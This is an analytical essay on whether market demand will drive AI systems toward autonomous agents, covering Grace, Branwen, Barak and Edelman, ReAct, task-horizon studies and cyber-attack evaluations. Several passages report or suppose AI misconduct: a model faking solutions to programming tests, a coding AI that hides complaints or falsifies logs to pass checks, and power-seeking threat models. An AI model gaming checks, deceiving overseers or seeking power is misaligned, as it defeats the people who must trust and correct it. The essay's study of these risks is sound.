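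Grace wrote that employers often prefer people who predictably follow the rules to people who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. One reader replied that employers in the effective altruism movement seemed to look for the opposite. Both observations are anecdotal. Employers also tend to give more freedom to people they have come to trust, which suggests that buyers will want more autonomy in AI systems as those systems become more reliable.

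### How strong the pressure is

Branwen had written that the pressure towards agents would always be there. Grace pointed out that this pressure has a finite strength, and that a disaster would require some particular amount of goal-directedness. Without some idea of both, we can't tell whether the pressure will cause a disaster within any given period. This is a good objection to the economic half of Branwen's argument, which shows that firms will tend to move towards agents if nothing else changes, but not how far they will move in ten years.

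Grace described, as an illustration and not a forecast, what the world might look like if the gap in the argument matters. In this world, demand is mostly for systems like GPT or DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, which turn an input into an output in a known way and don't try to bring anything about. Perhaps the world had been heading towards more agents, but ethical and safety concerns reduced demand for them, and companies found it easy to build something else. Some systems are at least as agentic as people, but they make up a small part of the economy.

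She also described a world full of AI systems that try to make money on the stock market, direct traffic or make Walmart as profitable as possible. They plan strategically and forecast how businesses will behave, but they act like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, so they don't invent nanotechnology to manipulate people's brains. Branwen would be right about the market in this world, where agents are everywhere, and wrong only in the world where most customers still want something like GPT.

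Some people expect weak agents to turn into strong ones by themselves, because a system with inconsistent preferences has a reason to make them consistent. Grace agreed that there may be some such pressure, but doubted that it would reliably produce a maximiser. A system with circular preferences among fruits might fix one inconsistency and be left with another circle. Her cleaning robot has no reflex that would lead it to consider whether its preferences are consistent. One reader objected that if such robots vary, the more goal-directed ones will surely outcompete the rest. That may be so, but people decide which robots to buy and copy, so the outcome again depends on what buyers want.

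### Harder goals

Jenner and Treutlein replied in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (October 2022) that much depends on how difficult the goal is. They called a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably achieves some objective, regardless of how it works internally. A system can drive a car across town without doing anything strange, but one that reliably achieves something all of humanity currently can't must, almost by definition, find a new way to do it. They thought most new ways would include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people.

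They expected people to keep setting harder goals. Some goals, such as preventing all diseases, are hard in themselves, while others get harder because of competition. If one political party uses AI to place its advertisements very effectively, the other party will find it harder to win. The hotel table leaves out competition. If other hotels start using systems that find new methods, an owner who keeps to listed offers will lose guests, and the benefit in that row will fall below 70.

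This is a strong reply to Grace's claim about buyers, because it explains why the level of autonomy they favour could keep rising. It's less convincing about what a new method must involve. AlphaGo found new ways to win without acquiring anything, since all it could do was place stones. Drexler had also discussed a goal as broad as curing cancer, which he expected people to divide into many tasks, such as modelling cells, running experiments and allocating money, with separate approval for the dangerous ones. Regulators already require much of that approval, but no regulator approves each new method of persuasion in a political campaign.

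Jenner and Treutlein agreed with Grace that people mostly won't build systems they know will turn out badly, but worried that people won't know. The harm might build up too slowly for anyone to notice, or safety methods might work up to some level of ability and then suddenly fail. They thought an important disagreement was whether developers could keep finding and fixing problems for long enough. Grace's buyers can avoid only the side effects they have seen or have reason to expect. Her argument holds up well if failures are mostly small and visible at first, but if the first serious failure is irreversible, buyers will have no chance to react to it.

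### Whether a strong agent would seize power

The claim that new methods will involve acquiring resources is a version of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek many of the same things, such as money, power and their own survival, because these are useful for almost any goal. In June 2026 the philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that none of the leading defences of this idea establishes a version strong enough to show that AI agents will disempower humanity. He allowed that there may be defences he didn't consider.

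Thorstad mainly argues that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it by any means available. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Agents might likewise seek some power without seeking enough to permanently disempower humanity. Anyone who expects them to seek that much has to show that they would care very little about the consequences for people.

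One common argument is that training often gives systems slightly wrong goals. For example, a simulated agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad replies that such examples mostly involve very simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean much better. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. This is fairly weak evidence, because a model can describe good behaviour and then behave badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet presumably understood what a programming test was for, but it still faked solutions. Faking solutions is very far from disempowering humanity, though, so his point about degree still holds.

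There is also a mathematical argument. A 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues shows, roughly, that for most possible goals an agent does at least as well by keeping its options open. In a simplified case, an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it values most, staying on is best three times out of four.

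Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states and there are three outcomes elsewhere, the same reasoning suggests that 97% of agents would go to Dreamland and stay. This seems absurd because counting possible goals reveals little about which goals training will produce. Similarly, it isn't mere luck that a person prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her.

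These objections work better against a general proof than against particular designs. Thorstad's bank robbery example works because he cares about several things. Gao's planner from 2020 scores its plans only by the number of paperclips, so the score would not penalize a robbery. GPT-3 might rarely have suggested one because it imitated people, but further training that rewarded only paperclips would weaken that protection. Thorstad's paper also has no bearing on whether agents outsell tools, because a harmless agent can still save its owner money.

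### How much programmers hand over

Someone who worked in high-frequency trading commented on Branwen's essay in 2022. They agreed that a system which only gives advice is too restricted, but saw a wide range of options between giving advice and full autonomy, and more between full autonomy and maximising some measure across the whole world. They expected autonomy to grow smoothly as systems proved capable and safe. They thought their own industry already used some of the most autonomous AI anywhere, but tightly limited what it could do. Another commenter replied that trading was a special case because narrow AI is enough for it, and that good limits would be hard to specify in messier work such as management.

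Even in trading, Branwen's own example of strong pressure towards autonomy, traders chose autonomy with strict limits. Programming is a better test of the reply because the tasks are much more varied and the agents can run almost any command.

According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* (2026), AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by April 2026, with human developers reviewing the results. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called the company's way of working "truly agentic", according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Engineers now supervise teams of agents instead of writing prompts for an AI to complete.

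These percentages measure who writes the code, not who makes the decisions. A programmer who accepts an AI's suggestions line by line and one who hands over a whole task could both report that AI wrote 75% of their code. In Google's best example, agents and engineers together finished a complex code migration six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier. This shows that agents are very useful to engineers, but not how well the agents would have done without the engineers.

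An October 2026 figure from Google DeepMind comes closer to measuring delegation. Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The remaining 12% or so is a lot of work to hand over completely, and does not fit a world in which nearly all demand is for systems like GPT. The lab is still far from full autonomy, even though it has excellent models and strong commercial reasons to save its engineers' time. But "steer or contribute" could cover anything from writing half the code to correcting one misunderstanding, and a person may steer an agent through a long task without approving each step.

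If people were still involved because the agents weren't good enough, the 88% should fall as models improve, and it is poor evidence about what buyers want. The agents' limitations were part of the reason in earlier work. *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* (The Decoder, 2026) reports METR's finding that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI solutions that pass automated tests, although the newest model in that study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025. There is also pressure to review less. *AI agents are great at writing new code* (Hale, 2026) describes human review as the next bottleneck.

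Usage figures may also overstate what users want. Jacobs reports in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* that Meta aimed to have agents assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups by the end of 2025. Google has tied the use of AI tools to performance reviews in some cases. The demand is still real, because the company is the buyer and pays both the programmers and the computing bill. But an employer may want more autonomy than the employee who has to clean up after the agent, much as Grace's buyers may want more than their neighbours do.

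The clearest sign of a buyer holding back for safety comes from AI development. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, but that Google would keep human oversight of the process because of concerns about losing control. Grace had suggested that such concerns could limit the demand for agents. They seem to have affected how Google supervises its agents more than how many it uses. Google would also suffer directly if it lost control of its own models, whereas a hotel owner whose system posts fake reviews has much less reason to supervise it.

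## How much autonomy adds to performance: Barak and Edelman's objection

Grace doubted that buyers would want very much autonomy. Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (November 2022) questioned how much autonomy would improve performance. They argued that an AI with far-reaching goals of its own may not do much better than people who use AI for shorter jobs. If they are right, a company could keep people in charge and still compete with companies that don't.

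Barak and Edelman were responding to the fear that AI systems will escape human control, not to Branwen's essay. But their argument limits his, because it implies that the advantage of agents over people with tools shrinks as goals become longer-term.

### Short-term and long-term goals

Barak and Edelman classify systems by how long-term their goals are, whereas Karnofsky classified them by who carries out the actions. A goal is short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as they can with a piece of software, a bridge design or a game of chess. Choosing shares to maximise next week's return is also short-term. A strategy to maximise a company's value over the next decade is long-term, because nobody can judge it with confidence until the company has tried it. They reserve the term "long-term" for goals on roughly the scale of taking over the world, which might involve setting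 up many companies and winning elections in several countries.

Barak and Edelman count many agents as short-term AI, a category they say "absolutely includes" systems that drive cars and execute trades. They also expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of scientific discovery within a few decades. They therefore grant most of what Branwen's economic argument needs, including his example of the trading firm.

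Barak and Edelman argue that AI could take control only if somebody built a powerful AI with long-term goals and if, in several key areas, only AIs with such goals were powerful. They accept for the sake of argument that a successful AI with long-term goals is possible, but they doubt that it would dominate, because it would have to beat people who also have very good AI. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI.

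This is like advanced chess, in which a human and a computer play as a team, except that here the team runs a company. Barak and Edelman admit in a footnote that the human on a chess team is now presumably superfluous, so they have to show that running a company is different.

### Why long plans may not pay

Their main reason is that the world is hard to predict. Sophisticated weather models forecast much better than simple ones a few days ahead, but weeks ahead they do little better than the seasonal average.

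A toy model shows why extra intelligence might buy so little. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches some limit Δ. If the error starts at ε, the forecast stays useful for

```
T = 2 × log₂(Δ/ε) days
```

If ε is 1/64 of the limit, T is 12 days. A forecaster who starts with a tenth of that error can see 6.6 days further ahead, and one who starts with a thousandth can see about 20 days further, for a total of about 32 days.

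Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish army entrance tests, in which men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors had scored about 1.2 above average, although they earned only a third as much. If processing information were the key to leading a company, Barak and Edelman would expect chief executives to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

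This is weak evidence. If intelligence and charisma are unrelated, only one person in 10,000 is in the top 1% for both, so companies have to compromise on both even if both help a lot. The Swedish scores also can't show what a mind far outside the human range would achieve. Edelman conceded in the comments that the point about chief executives "might be the weakest in the article", but added that even if smarter executives do perform better, short-term AI might supply what the extra intelligence provides.

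They also distinguished an AI adviser from an AI chief executive. The adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss and explain that this will increase the company's market share. A person can follow that reasoning and later check the result. The AI chief executive would pursue a strategy with no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that can be justified only by working through a huge number of possible replies. The company would have to follow it blindly for years. Barak and Edelman saw little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games, and they doubted that sensible boards would accept them.

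Boards may not need to fully understand a strategy, because checking an idea is usually easier than finding it. People took thousands of years to discover quantum mechanics, but undergraduates can learn it. This is a good reason to expect people to keep up with AI engineers, but a weaker reason to expect them to keep up with AI strategists, because Barak and Edelman define long-term strategies as ones nobody can confidently assess in advance.

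### Why training suits quick feedback

Their other reason is that errors compound during reinforcement learning, as they did in the GPT-3 wrappers, if a system gets a reward only at the end of a long series of actions. When each action has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, a run of 10 actions reaches the reward about 35% of the time, but a run of 100 does so only about once in 38,000 attempts, so the system has almost nothing to learn from. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, could go back to an earlier position and try a different move, but a company can't go back to last year and try a different decision.

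Barak and Edelman therefore expected developers to train powerful systems on short objectives, such as predicting the next token, even if people later used them for long jobs. They also expected most of a system's abilities to come from this training. An office worker reads perhaps two million tokens a year, while a future model might train on a trillion. (They equate this with five million years of reading, but by their own figures it is about 500,000.)

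Barak and Edelman argue that a system trained on short objectives has no particular reason to develop long-term goals, and they use GPT-3 as an example. After ten or so repetitions of the word "blah", the next word is almost certainly "blah" again. If GPT-3 were maximising its total score over text it wrote itself, it could repeat "blah" forever, making a few bad predictions at the start and nearly perfect ones after that. It doesn't do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately, on text that people had written.

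The example is convincing about GPT-3, but training on long tasks could become easier. If a model has learned enough from text to reduce the chance of a dead end from 10% to 1% per action, it completes 100 actions about 37% of the time, which leaves plenty of successes to reinforce. The pretrained predictor, which Barak later compared to a forklift, could therefore make it practical to train on much longer tasks.

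### Long tasks from short steps

Several readers replied that a system can do a long task without having learned from long tasks. One described an agent with only short-term goals that has learned to plan by imitating human planners. It writes a plan for maximising long-term profit, carries out the first step, then writes a new plan, so it would behave as if it wanted long-term profit. Edelman agreed that this was an interesting middle case, but thought it was closer to a long-term AI.

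Another reader suspected that most strategic thinking is ordinary short reasoning applied to questions about the distant future. Language models learn a lot about such questions from text, even though they train by predicting one token at a time.

Replanning also weakens the argument from unpredictability. A sailor can cross an ocean without a three-week weather forecast because a new forecast arrives every day. Similarly, an agent that adjusts to events can finish a project that runs far past the period anyone can predict. But people with AI advisers can adjust too, so this reply is better support for the claim that AI can handle long tasks than for the claim that it would outperform those people.

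Barak largely accepted that long tasks consist of short ones. He expected a self-driving car to get from New York to Los Angeles by driving from one point to the next, not by learning from whole trips rewarded only on arrival. One reader asked whether he was predicting that AI systems in, say, 2026 would be unable to work mostly by themselves for long periods, and offered to bet on it. Barak answered with a narrower forecast that such a system would consist of parts that each make progress a person can understand.

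### The slow reader at the top

Another commenter replied that a human chief executive can take in far less information than an AI. The commenter guessed that someone like Jeff Bezos can read about 1,000 pages of reports in a day, while an AI running Amazon could take in some 30 million times as much, down to each customer's clicks. If short-term AI systems condense all this into reports, the executive's reading speed limits how much of this information the company can use. If instead the systems' analyses more or less settle the strategy, the executive has little left to decide, and the commenter argued that the company has then built a long-term planner out of short-term systems.

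This is the same bottleneck Branwen described, except that the human is a reader at the top of the company instead of a reviewer at the end of each task. Barak answered a similar point by saying he could imagine an AI ten times better than him at proving theorems, but wasn't at all sure it would be ten times better than Joe Biden at being president, because a president isn't really limited by information processing. That is plausible for a job that consists largely of winning support, but less so for setting millions of prices at Amazon. Barak and Edelman would, however, be happy to leave prices to short-term AI.

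Small advantages can also matter a lot in a contest. A general who can forecast the weather one day further ahead than the enemy may win the battle, even if neither can forecast beyond two weeks. In the toy model, a tenfold improvement adds only 6.6 days, but those days could decide the outcome. So power doesn't necessarily have diminishing returns just because prediction does.

One commenter argued that if an AI and a human leader with AI advisers are about equally competent, other people will probably prefer to deal with the human, whom they consider less dangerous. Barak agreed, and said that voters choose presidents for how well the candidates' interests match their own, not for cognitive ability. Human leaders would keep this advantage even if the argument from chaos failed, but only as long as people distrust AI more than they distrust each other.

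### How short training might produce longer goals

According to the most detailed reply, companies will indeed want AI for short jobs, but the AI could develop long-term goals anyway. Suppose a company trains an AI to write code. The company can judge the code by reading it, or by running it and looking at what users report in the first hour. Running the code is probably the better test of quality, but it also rewards the AI for writing code that hides complaints or falsifies the logs.

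If the company discovers the deception months later, it will be tempted to use those cases as examples of what not to do. The AI may then learn to be honest, or it may learn to avoid only deception that the company would eventually discover, which requires caring about what happens months later. The commenter's wild guess was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem with the methods of the time.

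Edelman replied that a company using a deceptive AI is like one with a dishonest employee. The deception hurts its own profits, so it has a strong reason to deal with the cause. He accepted that the worry would be convincing if nearly all the harm fell on outsiders. But the company also has to recognise the cause, and it cannot tell from the logs whether the deception has stopped or just no longer shows up there.

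### What acting added in ReAct

In October 2022, a month before the essay, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) compared the same language model with and without the ability to act. It used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, with a few worked examples in the prompt and no further training. In some examples the model only reasoned in words, in others it only acted, and in the ReAct examples it alternated between the two.

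There were four tests. HotpotQA has questions that draw on at least two Wikipedia articles, and FEVER has factual claims to check. For these, the model could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it or give its answer. ALFWorld is a text game in which the player does household tasks, such as finding a pepper shaker and putting it in a drawer. WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products, where the model had to buy something that matched a description. These were PaLM's success rates, in per cent:

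| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 28.7 | 57.1 | – | – |
| Reason only | 29.4 | 56.3 | – | – |
| Act only | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| Reason and act | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |

The ALFWorld figures are for the best of six sets of examples. With ReAct, the average over all six was 57%.

Letting the model act, by looking things up on Wikipedia, slightly lowered its score on HotpotQA, whether or not it also reasoned. Without Wikipedia, its score rose to 33.4% when Yao and colleagues had it reason through each question 21 times and took the most common answer. The best result, 35.1%, came from using ReAct and falling back on this vote when ReAct failed to produce an answer.

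The search function was partly responsible, since it returned only the first five sentences of a page. In a sample of wrong answers, useless search results caused 23% of ReAct's failures. Reasoning errors caused another 47%, including cases where the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. But acting made the model more truthful. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the sampled failures when the model only reasoned, and none when it could also search. That probably explains the gain of almost five points on FEVER, where a small factual difference can decide whether a claim is true.

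The larger gains, on ALFWorld and WebShop, came from adding reasoning to action. Neither test has a reasoning-only score, so the results can't show what acting added. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later traced ReAct's success in tasks like ALFWorld mainly to how closely the prompt's examples resembled the test tasks. It found that replacing words in the examples with synonyms could disrupt the model's performance.

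Yao and colleagues also ran ReAct on a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. It did better than PaLM, scoring 78.4% against 70.9% on ALFWorld and 30.8% against 29.4% on a sample of 500 HotpotQA questions. By late 2022, a descendant of GPT-3 could complete most tasks in a simple simulated house if it saw the result of each action. But they did not run this model without acting or without reasoning, so the scores don't show how much either contributed to its performance.

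None of this measures autonomy in the strict sense, because a person could have approved every search without changing the scores, as with WebGPT. In one ALFWorld game, the model was failing because it had written down something false. A person deleted that sentence and added some hints to a later thought, and the model then completed the task. This is only one example, but it is the kind of teamwork Barak and Edelman had in mind, in which the person corrects the reasoning and the model takes the dozens of small actions.

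### How long a task AI can complete

ReAct's scores are now dated, and later studies measured how long a task an AI can complete by itself. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, first timed human experts on a range of mostly software tasks. An AI's "time horizon" is how long human experts take to do the tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. For o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, it was about 110 minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives four minutes for GPT-4, on a somewhat different set of tasks.

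Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. By late 2026 the strongest agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Kwa and colleagues credit the growth mainly to improvements in reliability, reasoning, tool use and the ability to adapt to mistakes. An agent that can recover from its mistakes avoids the exponential decline that worried Barak and Edelman, or at least faces a much slower one.

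These results contradict the most natural reading of the essay's claim that AI would have a "sweet spot" at a horizon that is not too long. Barak had suggested in the comments that rising training costs and scarce data might keep that horizon fairly short for a long time, but it has moved from minutes to hours and beyond within a few years. Another reader had warned that if companies build only "short-term" AI but the length of job that counts as short keeps growing, the restriction will protect people less each year.

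However, finishing half of the tasks of a given length is a low standard for unsupervised work. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that there is quite a gap between the horizons for 50% and 80% success. If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, and h is its 50% horizon, it completes a task of length t with probability

```
0.5^(t/h)
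```

With a horizon of 110 minutes, it would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 35 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about a minute and a half. An employer who needs 99% reliability would still want someone to check its work on longer tasks.

Software can also score all of these tasks automatically, so even the long ones are short-term in Barak and Edelman's sense. A large program may take a month to write, but people can test it when it is done. A ten-year business strategy is hard because its success depends on what competitors, customers and governments do in the meantime. A longer time horizon on software tasks shows that AI can do more work without help, but only suggests that it might also plan well against people.

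### Attacks on a network with nobody defending it

Hacking is closer to a contest. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks in which a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a company's network, and the attack takes 32 steps. AISI reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

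Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On attacks that require planning and recovery from failures, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. On challenges that involve finding unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% at the easy level and from 17% to 39% at the hard level, but neither model solved any at the top level, "Elite".

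Progress has also been getting faster. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In November 2025, it had estimated eight months.

These results indicate that, in cybersecurity, an agent can now sometimes choose its own intermediate steps and complete a long, difficult operation without a person guiding it. OpenAI rates a model's cyber abilities as "Critical" if, for example, the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. After preliminary tests of Astra, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

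But Barak and Edelman had listed hacking among the things AI would do better than people. Barak called it a fairly well-specified task, because anyone can check whether an attack works. He expected attackers and defenders to compete, both using AI to find weaknesses, and saw no reason why either side should necessarily gain an advantage. AISI's tests don't show whether either side would, because its simulated networks have no active defenders and models aren't penalized for setting off alerts.

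Human control could weaken even if attackers and defenders were evenly matched. If an attacking agent moves from one computer to the next in seconds, a defender who has to approve each countermeasure will be too late. Companies might then let their defensive systems act alone, and people would decide only what to protect and how much to spend. Barak and Edelman could accept this, since a system that blocks intrusions has a short-term goal. Branwen could accept it too, since people would no longer approve each action where speed matters.

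No one has yet tested whether AI has a strategic advantage over people who use AI. A fair test would give two teams the same models and budget, with people making the main decisions on one team and AI making them on the other, and have them compete for long enough that neither could foresee the outcome. ReAct, METR's measurements of task length and AISI's attacks did not include an opposing team of this kind. The test would also be slow, because the results of a ten-year strategy would not be known for ten years.
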